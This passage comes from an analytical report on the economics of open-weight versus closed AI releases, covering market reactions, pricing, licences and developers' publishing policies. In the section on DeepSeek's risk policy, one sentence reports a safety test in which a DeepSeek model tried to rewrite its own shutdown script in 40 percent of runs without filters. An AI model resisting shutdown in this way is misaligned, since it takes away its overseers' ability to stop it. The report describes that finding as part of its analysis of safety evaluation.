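DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but most of the share-price reaction came a week later, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Taboga measures it over a single trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Share prices reacted almost immediately to Kimi K3, and the measurement window runs from the close on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July.

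| Change in price | R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

The American indices fell by nearly the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga interprets the January 2025 fall as a response to news about the cost of making AI. DeepSeek had reported spending $5.6 million on computing for R1's base model, compared with the roughly $170 million that Stanford's AI Index estimates for the largest Llama 3.1 model. If frontier models were that cheap to make, their developers would need fewer Nvidia chips.

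Moonshot made no comparable claim about Kimi K3. In Taboga's interpretation, investors learned of one more credible supplier of near-frontier models, which was worst for companies that sold little else. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they have cloud services and other large businesses, and their shares barely moved.

The cost figures behind the first episode were weaker evidence than the market's reaction suggests. DeepSeek's total left out earlier research, failed experiments and the reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1, though a later peer-reviewed account put the cost of that last step at only about $294,000. The dollar figures imply a thirtyfold difference from Llama 3.1, but Epoch AI's estimates of computing power imply a difference of about elevenfold. DeepSeek had also published the base model's cost in December 2024, a month before Nvidia's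 shares fell. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so investors who sold because they expected demand for chips to shrink were wrong, at least over that period.

Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga warns that the figures are not estimates of what the releases caused. They aren't upper bounds either, because other news could have raised prices as well as lowered them. Nvidia, for instance, fell by less than the semiconductor index in July 2026, so its loss is weak evidence of Kimi K3's effect.

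### How much of Zhipu's fall was due to Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in the early hours of 17 July, Beijing time, before the Hong Kong exchange opened. Zhipu's shares fell 28.49 percent that day and MiniMax's fell 15.62 percent, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). The 35.1 percent fall that Taboga reports for Zhipu therefore includes a fall of about 9 percent on 16 July, before the release. His window also leaves out 20 July, the next trading day, when Zhipu fell another 19.56 percent, bringing its loss over the two sessions after the release to 42 percent.

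张 (2026) points out in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* ("Zhipu plunges, and Kimi was only the trigger") that Zhipu had other troubles. By the end of June, the company had used 93 percent of the money from its January listing. It had just raised about 31.4 billion Hong Kong dollars by selling new shares at 1,588 each, and expected to spend all of it by the end of 2027. Four days after the sale closed, the shares were at 1,107. Investors had been paying for growth in Zhipu's subscription and API revenue, and Kimi K3 was aimed at the same customers as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, those with long documents and large codebases.

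Both companies' shares had also been falling for some time. 东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026) puts their peaks at HK$2,980 for Zhipu in June and HK$1,330 for MiniMax in March. TechWeb's figures imply that they closed at about HK$1,548 and HK$256 on 16 July. Zhipu had lost nearly half its peak value before Moonshot's release, and MiniMax four fifths.

No one could download Kimi K3 during those days either, because Moonshot did not release the weights until 27 July. Investors may have been anticipating the free weights or reacting to a strong new competitor, which would have hurt Zhipu even if Moonshot had kept the model closed. The same sequence occurred in October, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares had already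 dropped sharply by then, according to *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (IT-Times, 2026).

R1's weights were available from the first day, but according to Taboga, investors cared mostly about its cost. Neither episode isolates the effect of openness.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of model releases on markets by comparing 47 releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and August 2025. It concentrates on US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields rise when bond prices fall.

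Björkegren estimates the average change in yields beyond the general trend for each day from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, separately for open and closed models. A day that falls within the windows of several releases counts towards each. The total change is the sum of the daily estimates.

Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference, 0.27 to 0.30 points, would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The rise around open releases is less certain on its own. Corporate bond yields moved similarly, and for inflation-protected bonds the difference was smaller, at 0.15 to 0.18 points.

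Open models are usually weaker than closed ones, and more of them are Chinese, so Björkegren also divided the releases by test score, distance from the frontier and, among the open ones, country of origin. None of these differences explained the pattern. One possible explanation is that open models let more kinds of firms invest in AI, and that these firms' borrowing pushes up interest rates. Investors might also expect faster growth, or greater danger, from open models. Björkegren doesn't choose between these explanations.

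The estimated effects are large enough to raise doubts. Added together, they imply that closed releases lowered 30-year yields by 3 to 4 percentage points in under three years and open releases raised them by about 3, when long-term yields averaged only about 4.25 percent. The 47 windows of 31 days also add up to 1,457 days, about twice the number of trading days in the period, which left few days outside the windows from which to estimate the normal trend. Björkegren repeated the analysis with randomly chosen dates and with shorter and longer windows. The difference between open and closed releases mostly held, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the trend.

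That supports the paper's conclusion that investors may expect different economic effects from open and closed releases, but it is weak evidence about which companies gain. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of these differences could be chance. When Björkegren included 2025, Google and Amazon shares did better around open releases.

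*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found a clearer response in shares. It ranked American companies by how closely their shares followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter. Over the five days around a release from a leading developer, shares in the top-ranked companies outperformed those in the bottom-ranked companies by 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percent after adjustment for standard risk factors. Releases from other developers had less effect. But the paper counts DeepSeek and Meta among the leading developers, so it compares famous laboratories with less famous ones.

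### What open and closed models cost

Unlike Kimi K3, R1 was far cheaper than the closed models of its time. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of running every test in the Artificial Analysis index. Taboga reports this cost only for the 2026 models.

| Model | Input | Output | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2025** | | | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 | |
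| OpenAI o1-preview | 15.00 | 60.00 | |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 | |
| **July 2026** | | | |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 5,631 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 | 712 |

R1's tokens cost about one twenty-seventh as much as those of o1-preview, which also wrote out long reasoning. Even if R1 had needed five times as many tokens per answer, each answer would have cost less than a fifth as much. GPT-4o's output tokens cost 4.6 times as much as R1's, but GPT-4o answered without a long chain of reasoning, so R1 could easily have cost more per question.

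Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the full set of tests cost only 29 percent less. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. At Moonshot's list price, those tokens account for about four fifths of what it cost to test Kimi K3. The model was also slow, generating 33 tokens a second compared with 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73 for Fable 5.

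Its price was not unusual for a strong open model. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July 2026, assuming nine input tokens per output token. The median open model near the frontier was only about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2, although DeepSeek's V4 Flash was about 90 percent cheaper.

### How free weights limit prices

Anyone with enough processors can download an open model and sell access to it. Suppose renting the processors costs 4 dollars for every million tokens they produce. If one host charges 15 dollars, another can charge 10, and competition can push the price down to little more than 4. The developer can't raise its own price to recover its training costs, because hosts without those costs would undercut it. Developers of closed models of similar quality face the same pressure, and can charge more than the hosts only if they offer something the hosts don't.

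A licence can raise this limit. If the developer takes 30 percent of revenue, a host with costs of 4 dollars must charge 4 / (1 − 0.3), or about 5.70 dollars, to cover them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name, as Willison notes, but its licence for Kimi K3 requires most cloud resellers to make an agreement with the company. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* explains that Moonshot almost certainly needs outside hosts to meet demand, and can use these agreements to collect part of what they earn. Amazon's cloud similarly pays Zhipu according to how much GLM-5.3 is used. Zhipu's shares rose by over 5 percent on the news, according to a headline listed in 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026).

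The limit is also loose when processors are scarce, because a host with no spare capacity has no reason to undercut anyone.

### OpenAI's price cuts after Kimi K3

OpenAI lowered its prices three times in the ten weeks after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The cuts were reported at the end of July (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Cuts Prices on Select Models to Make High-Volume Work Economical*, 2026), in August (Business Standard, *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%*, 2026), and in September (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026).

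| Input / output price, dollars per million tokens | Mid-July | After the summer cuts | GPT-6 version, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 5.00 / 30.00 | 4.00 / 20.00 | 2.00 / 10.00 |
| Luna | about 1.00 / 6.00 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.10 / 0.50 |

The July price for Luna follows from the 80 percent cut that PYMNTS reported and the later price in 智东西's *OpenAI连发两款GPT‑6新模型！API价格腰斩* (2026).

Kimi K3 can hardly explain the cuts to Luna, which was already much cheaper. Low-priced models such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash were closer competitors. OpenAI attributed the September cuts to more efficient computation and better reuse of stored results. A company whose costs are falling may lower its prices without pressure from open models. Competition and falling costs probably both contributed, but the dates don't show how much each did.

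By September, the closed model GPT-6 Luna cost less than DeepSeek charged for its own open-weight V4.1-Flash. 智东西 gives DeepSeek's off-peak prices as 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output (about 15 and 60 cents). Open weights are free, but running the model still costs money, so a closed developer that runs its model efficiently can charge less than an open one.

Chinese start-ups cut prices too. Zhipu introduced a model in August at a tenth of its flagship's price, and MiniMax released a cheap model in October. On 22 October MiniMax's shares closed below their January issue price for the first time, and Zhipu's closed at HK$460.80, about 85 percent below their peak. Eastmoney (东方财富网) blamed the declines on the price war, a weak Hong Kong market and the prospect that early shareholders would become free to sell.

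### Why closed developers kept growing

Open models accounted for most of the growth on OpenRouter, but closed models grew too. Taboga estimates that weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose 39-fold, from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Their share of all tokens fell from 64 to 23 percent over the same period. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter accounts for only about 2 percent of worldwide use.

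Taboga's main explanation is that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. A coding product such as Claude Code also includes software that assembles requests, runs tools, searches for current information and recovers from failures. Someone who downloads a model has to build or buy that software.

Switching models also takes work, since a company may have to reconnect its databases, reset its permissions and rewrite tests tuned to the old model's behavior. An analysis that Taboga cites found that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. The closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which performed about 90 percent as well. Closed models' share later fell, which suggests that these obstacles delay switching more than they prevent it. The start-up Lindy reportedly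 moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Serving capacity protects companies that have it from rivals that don't. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away subscribers because it lacked capacity. Closed developers benefit less from a rival's shortage once other hosts can run that rival's model.

Banks, hospitals and government offices want a supplier that promises to protect their data and that they can sue, and downloading a model doesn't give them one. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, relied on this argument in July when he called the fall in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares "misplaced". *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that he did not believe American enterprises would adopt Chinese open models to save money, though Cursor and Lindy had already done so. An American cloud company can host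 a Chinese model and sign the contract with the customer, but it can't vouch for how the developer trained the model.

Finally, developers with many users collect data on which answers people accept and which they correct. How long this advantage lasts depends on how well distillation works. Taboga doubts that copying answers is enough for long tasks. If a student model has a probability ε of departing from its teacher's path at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

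1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a student model has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, its chance of at least one error is about 10 percent over ten steps and 63 percent over a hundred. A student trained only on its teacher's successful paths may be unable to recover from an error. But a rival can teach recovery with its own reinforcement learning, so distillation can still be useful, though it is incomplete.

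### Faster engineers, poorer companies

A free model can both help a competitor's researchers and take away its customers. The net effect on the competitor depends mostly on what else it sells.

| Company | Technical effect | Commercial effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up selling a similar model (Zhipu, MiniMax) | Can study and reuse the weights | Large loss, with little other income |
| Developer with other businesses (Alibaba, Tencent) | Same | Smaller loss, and it can sell cloud services for the free model |
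| Closed frontier developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Smaller, because its own models are stronger | Loses routine work and some power over prices |
| Maker of applications (Cursor) | Can build on the weights | Gains from lower costs |
| Chipmaker (Nvidia) | Little | Gains if cheap models increase total use by enough |

From 27 July, Zhipu's engineers could examine Kimi K3 and read Moonshot's technical report, which may have saved them time. But at October's share price, Zhipu would have had to sell about three and a half times as many new shares to raise the same amount as in July. The same release might speed up a rival's next model by some weeks and delay the one after that because the rival can't pay for it, though nobody has measured either effect.

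Open-weight releases do the most commercial damage to independent start-ups. Alibaba can use a competitor's free model and pay for its own research from other income, and a government can replace a laboratory's lost revenue. An American developer that released a strong model to weaken Chinese competitors would therefore do the least harm to those with the most secure funding, while giving all of them the same weights.

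## Developers' own decisions to open or close their models

Share prices reflect what outsiders expect a release to do. A developer knows more about its own costs and plans, and it bears the consequences, so its choice to publish or withhold weights is evidence of what it expects. That choice is usually better evidence than the developer's stated reasons, because companies often describe commercial decisions as public services.

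### Meta's reasons for giving Llama away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave his reasons for releasing the company's models openly in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Most of them concern Meta's own interests. Apple's control of the iPhone had kept Meta from building features it wanted, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He expected outsiders to write tools for Llama and adapt chips to it, which they would not do for a model that only Meta used. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because suppliers then standardised on them. Meta also did not sell access to its models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue.

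He also expected AI to remain so competitive that releasing any one model would not give away a large advantage over the next best. Commey similarly argues that a release adds little when substitutes arrive quickly.

Zuckerberg rejected calls for Meta to close its models to keep them from China, arguing that this wouldn't work. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal. In his view, a world of closed models would leave a few large companies and hostile states with the best AI, while start-ups and universities went without it.

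Zuckerberg was right about the size. At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes. But a release makes a difference even if theft is possible. If spies steal unreleased models at a rate of 0.5 a year in Commey's formula, they have a 39 percent chance of holding a given model after a year, whereas a release gives it to them on the first day. A release also gives the model to every company in China, while a spy agency might not share what it steals. Zuckerberg's argument from competition was stronger, since Alibaba had already released a model about as good as the middle-sized Llama 3.1.

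### The change of tone in 2025

A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he told investors that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and that Meta was debating whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. The letter had not given this reason. He still expected Meta to release leading open models.

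Meta had already expressed the safety reservation in a February 2025 framework, under which it would withhold models that posed a high risk of catastrophic misuse. The worry about competitors was a bigger departure from the 2024 essay.

Meta's doubts about open releases may have come partly from China. CNBC reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek's use of parts of Llama's architecture had made some people at Meta doubt the open approach. Bloomberg reported the same month that Meta was distilling from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to help train its next model. If Bloomberg's report is correct, Meta was learning from competitors' open models while considering closing its own.

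### Which Muse models are open

Meta's rebuilt AI group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as closed, a departure from Meta's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Two open models followed within about six months.

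| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | 10 August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | 15 October 2026 | Open |

Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-source model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Scott (2026) reports in *Meta (NASDAQ: META) Launches Muse Glimmer Model* that Zuckerberg used the occasion to call for changes in American policy on open weights. Meta also released a far larger model, Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says the model uses 42 billion of its weights at a time and is built for coding and agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Three days earlier, Meta had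 released models for running personal and professional agents, according to Riley (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*. If Muse Spark Open was the most capable US open-weight model at its release, as Meta claims, the Muse Wonder models were either closed or less capable.

Safety doesn't explain this sequence well. *Life After Llama* found that the closed Muse Spark led on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and agentic work. Those abilities matter most for cyberattacks, yet Meta released a model built for them six months later. Meta may have improved its safeguards in the meantime, or decided that the release added little risk because Kimi K3 was already public. But then the April model should have been safe enough to release too, unless it was dangerous in some other way.

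Fear of helping rivals better explains why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights. Meta presented the model as proof that its redesigned architecture worked, and publishing the weights would have shown competitors the design after Meta had spent a year and billions of dollars rebuilding its AI group. By October, Kimi K3's weights had been public for eleven weeks, so rivals had less to gain from a large Meta model.

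Meta also had less to gain from openness in April than in 2024. Programmers had moved to Qwen, so fewer of them would have written tools for a new Meta model. In Mladenovic and colleagues' comparison, a developer should switch from open to closed if its own gain from a release shrinks while its rivals' gain stays the same. By autumn there was an opening for a strong American alternative to the Chinese models, and AFP's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presented Muse Spark Open as one. Lost advantage and concern about competitors together explain Meta's course better than safety does, though the dates can't show which mattered more.

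Meta also released a closed model without leading the field. Fortune (2026) reported that even the July version, Muse Spark 1.1, trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding leaderboard. Zuckerberg described the company's focus as strong models "at very low cost", and he sounded more like the head of a company selling a service than he had in his 2024 essay.

### Why Chinese laboratories release weights

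Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained why the company opens its models in a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. He thought keeping models closed protects a company only temporarily, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as a team that had learned to innovate. He also thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and that it helped attract researchers, who like to see others follow their work. It was easier for Liang to take this view than for most founders, because his hedge fund paid for the research.

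Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, initially held the opposite view. Its founder, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall further behind closed ones. In February 2025, after R1's release, he said that opening a model would lead more people to try it, and Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family that June. A company that badly needs users may give up fees to attract them, particularly if few customers were paying.

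For Moonshot, the hardware shortage was another reason. Suppose customers want 300 units of work a month at $15 each, and Moonshot has enough processors for only 100.

| | Kept closed | Released with a licence fee | Released without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price after competition | $15 | $10 | $10 |
| Moonshot's own sales | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 30 percent of other hosts' sales | none | $600 | none |
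| Total | $1,500 | $1,600 | $1,000 |

In this example, a release pays only if Moonshot can charge the other hosts, as its licence for Kimi K3 allows. If Moonshot had processors for all 300 units, keeping the model closed would bring in $4,500, and a release would bring in at most $3,000, even if no customer left. The example leaves out the possibility that a company with too many customers could raise its price. But it shows how a shortage of processors can make a release increase a developer's income instead of reducing it, and why a developer might stop releasing weights once it has enough hardware.

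Moonshot kept exclusive control of Kimi K3 for ten days before publishing the weights. This probably earned it little. If a model's share of revenue halves every twelve weeks, as Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter, its first ten days bring in about 8 percent of its lifetime revenue.

The hardware shortage affects other Chinese companies too. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes Chinese support for open weights as a deliberate response to constraints. Releases partly make up for a shortage of compute that leading Chinese AI founders think has left the country about two years behind. They also give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for, so a free Chinese model can increase demand for Chinese chips. On this account, American chip controls have made Chinese releases more likely, because laboratories that can't serve foreign customers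 can still let other companies serve them.

Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted an end to the Chinese releases ever since R1, yet the releases have continued. Stanford HAI found several strategies for the developers to turn adoption into income but considered their long-term prospects uncertain.

Some Chinese developers have therefore kept their more profitable models closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a hosted service, while it gave away many smaller ones. In 2026 it also kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed, and Zhipu withheld the weights of GLM-5-Turbo, a fast model for agents. Alibaba wants customers for its cloud and Zhipu wants subscribers, and a free small model can bring in customers for either company. Neither was protecting a technical lead, since none of these closed models was the best in the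 world.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a twelve-page document on its website, *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要* ("Summary of DeepSeek's policy for managing systemic AI risks"). In it, DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights but said for the first time when it would withhold them. Both 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) described the document in detail.

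Under the policy, DeepSeek approves a model separately for its own hosted service and for download. It assesses four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. For each, it compares the new model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the leading closed models.

| Level | Ability in the area concerned | Condition for publishing the weights |
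|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, mitigations, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | As for L2, and the analysis must leave a documented margin of safety |

Suppose DeepSeek used the simulated network attack in which Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps and the best closed model completed 28.5. A model that completed 15 steps would be at L1 for cyberattacks, one that completed 20 would be at L2, and one that completed 29 would be at L3. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* ("DeepSeek sets a threshold for open releases"), stresses that overall rankings do not affect a model's level. A model that is mediocre overall could therefore be at L3 in a single area.

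DeepSeek also tests a model without the filters used in its hosted version, because those filters don't come with the download. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the filters and 12 percent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. For models at L2, DeepSeek also prioritises safeguards that keep working after release and considers releasing the model in stages.

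Because the levels are relative, a competitor's release can loosen DeepSeek's rule. If Moonshot published a model that completed 22 steps, DeepSeek's 20-step model would drop from L2 to L1 even though its abilities hadn't changed. Two companies could take turns releasing slightly stronger models, each adding little to what was already public, until the public had a model that neither would have released in one go. DeepSeek may have foreseen this, since its risk estimates must cover a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one.

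The four dangers do not include helping a competitor. The policy could still keep a model from competitors, because L3 applies when a DeepSeek model is as good as the best closed ones, which is also when the company could charge the most for it. DeepSeek does not set fixed numerical limits or promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin, so if it keeps such a model closed, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the reason was safety or money. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy, open release of its strongest models to face stricter review"), doubts whether companies will keep promises of this kind when safety and commercial interests conflict.

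The status of the policy is uncertain. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December. The article relied on copies that readers had saved and gave no reason for the removal. It adds that Alibaba and Tencent recently said they would instead reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make releasing the weights less risky. Someone with enough data and compute might restore that ability by fine-tuning.

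### OpenAI before and after gpt-oss

OpenAI's founders discussed how open to be long before the company had anything valuable to protect, when it was behind other laboratories but expected to overtake them. In a 2016 email that OpenAI published in 2024, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

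OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 after holding them back for months over possible misuse. It has offered its flagship models only as hosted services since GPT-3 in 2020. In 2023 it also withheld the architecture and training methods of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety in its technical report. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

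On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release of R1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, that the issue was not its top priority and that its lead would be smaller than before. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August and presented it as a way for the world to build on American technology and democratic values.

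OpenAI gave up little by releasing gpt-oss. In its own tests, the larger gpt-oss model was about as good as o4-mini, a small closed model from April, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after the release. In a study published with the weights, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly better in biology than other open models. DeepSeek's policy uses the same two comparisons.

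Since then OpenAI has kept its flagship models closed, though it signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights. It can support open models in general without contradiction while selling better ones. A developer in that position may even want good free models to exist if they take more customers from its competitors than from itself.

### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia has less reason than any of these companies to worry about who uses its models. It earns its money from chips, and a company that downloads an Nvidia model to compete with OpenAI will probably run it on Nvidia's processors. For some of its Nemotron models, Nvidia has also published much of the training data and the training recipes, which leading laboratories almost never do.

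Nvidia plans to spend 26 billion dollars on the models over five years, or 5.2 billion a year. Its revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was 82 billion, or 328 billion at an annual rate. If the company keeps about three quarters of each additional dollar of sales as gross profit, the models pay for themselves if they raise revenue by about 2 percent. They might do that just by ensuring that the software most developers use is still designed around Nvidia's chips.

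Nvidia has less to gain from helping Chinese rivals, because export controls limit what it can sell them. A Chinese laboratory that learns from Nemotron but trains on Huawei's processors benefits without paying Nvidia. Nvidia's releases are therefore good evidence that helping other model developers costs it little, but they don't show that the help is small.

### The case that closed developers make

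Developers of closed models rarely argue in public that open weights would help their competitors. They usually cite the risk of misuse and the fact that a released model can't be recalled. In the 2023 interview, Sutskever said that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, it made no sense to open it up, and that OpenAI had been wrong to do so earlier.

Anthropic's reply to the July letter played down the role of openness in the rivalry with China. The company is more concerned about distillation backed by a state that wants to overtake the United States. It says distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of the best American models but does not make them equal or better. It wants action against distillation and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than a ban on open models.

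This position also suits Anthropic's business. Measures against distillation protect its product, and compulsory tests would add little work, since it already tests its models. The tests could be harder on open developers, because a company that hosts a model can respond to a bad result by adding filters, while an open developer has to make the model itself safe or not release it. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and a company worried only about cheap competition would have had more to gain from a ban.

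Amodei had made a related commercial argument in a July 2025 podcast, calling openness a red herring. He said he cares whether a competitor's new model is good, not whether it is open, because someone still has to host it and make it run fast. Price competition between hosts has since shown that openness matters commercially, at least for routine work.

Leading companies have been more cautious with research papers than this argument suggests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of publications and could delay strategic papers on generative AI by six months. Papers earn no fees, so protecting revenue from the model cannot directly explain the delay. The company evidently thought its methods would help competitors.

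### Do followers open and leaders close?

Mladenovic and colleagues' game predicts that laggards will release their models and leaders will not. Many of the best-known decisions fit this prediction, but quite a few do not.

| Developer and model | Position at the time | Decision | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Leader | Closed | Yes |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 (2026) | Leader | Closed | Yes |
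| Meta, Llama to Llama 3.1 (2023–24) | Behind | Open | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | Behind | Open | Yes |
| Baidu, Ernie 4.5 (2025) | Behind | Open | Yes |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (2026) | Slightly behind | Open | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Leader | Open after a delay | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large (2024) | Behind | Closed | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max (2025) | Behind | Closed | No |
| Zhipu, GLM-5-Turbo (2026) | Behind | Closed | No |
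| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Behind | Closed | No |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the number of each kind means little, but the kinds of exception are more informative. All but one are followers that kept a model closed, and the other, GPT-2, dates from before language models earned much money. Since 2020, leaders have almost always kept their best models closed, while followers have opened some and closed others. This agrees with the modest correlation in *Open Sourcing GPTs*.

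Followers tend to close a model when they can charge for it. Mistral began with free models and then offered its first large one, Mistral Large, only as a paid service. Mladenovic and colleagues' game can't explain such cases because it leaves out revenue, but the economic model in *Open Sourcing GPTs* can. OpenAI's gpt-oss is harder to classify because OpenAI was a leader and the model was well below its best. The release fits the idea that companies decide whether to open each model according to how much it can still earn.

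Leading developers also keep models closed to protect revenue, so their behaviour is weaker evidence that releases help rivals. OpenAI would keep its best model closed even if competitors could learn nothing from the weights, because other hosts would undercut its price. Leaders' growing secrecy about their methods is stronger evidence. Some licences also suggest a fear of rivals. When Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of the year-old Grok 2 in August 2025, it prohibited their use to train other models. Meta, by contrast, had loosened its licence with Llama 3.1.

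When a follower releases its weights, it has presumably concluded that the benefits outweigh the help it gives competitors. But a company counts only the competitors that can hurt it. In 2024 Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, which already had models about as good as Llama 3.1, so a release gave them little. Meta does not operate its services in China, so if Llama saved a Chinese laboratory six months, Meta lost almost nothing, though the harm to the United States could have been much larger.

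## Government assessments and the policies built on them

The US government has to care what Llama did for developers in China, whereas Meta could disregard it because Meta doesn't compete with them there. Since 2024, American officials and legislators have proposed licensing exports of weights, exempted open weights from export controls, encouraged American developers to release more open weights, and threatened to block Chinese ones. They had very little evidence of how much a release speeds up a rival.

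### The ENFORCE Act

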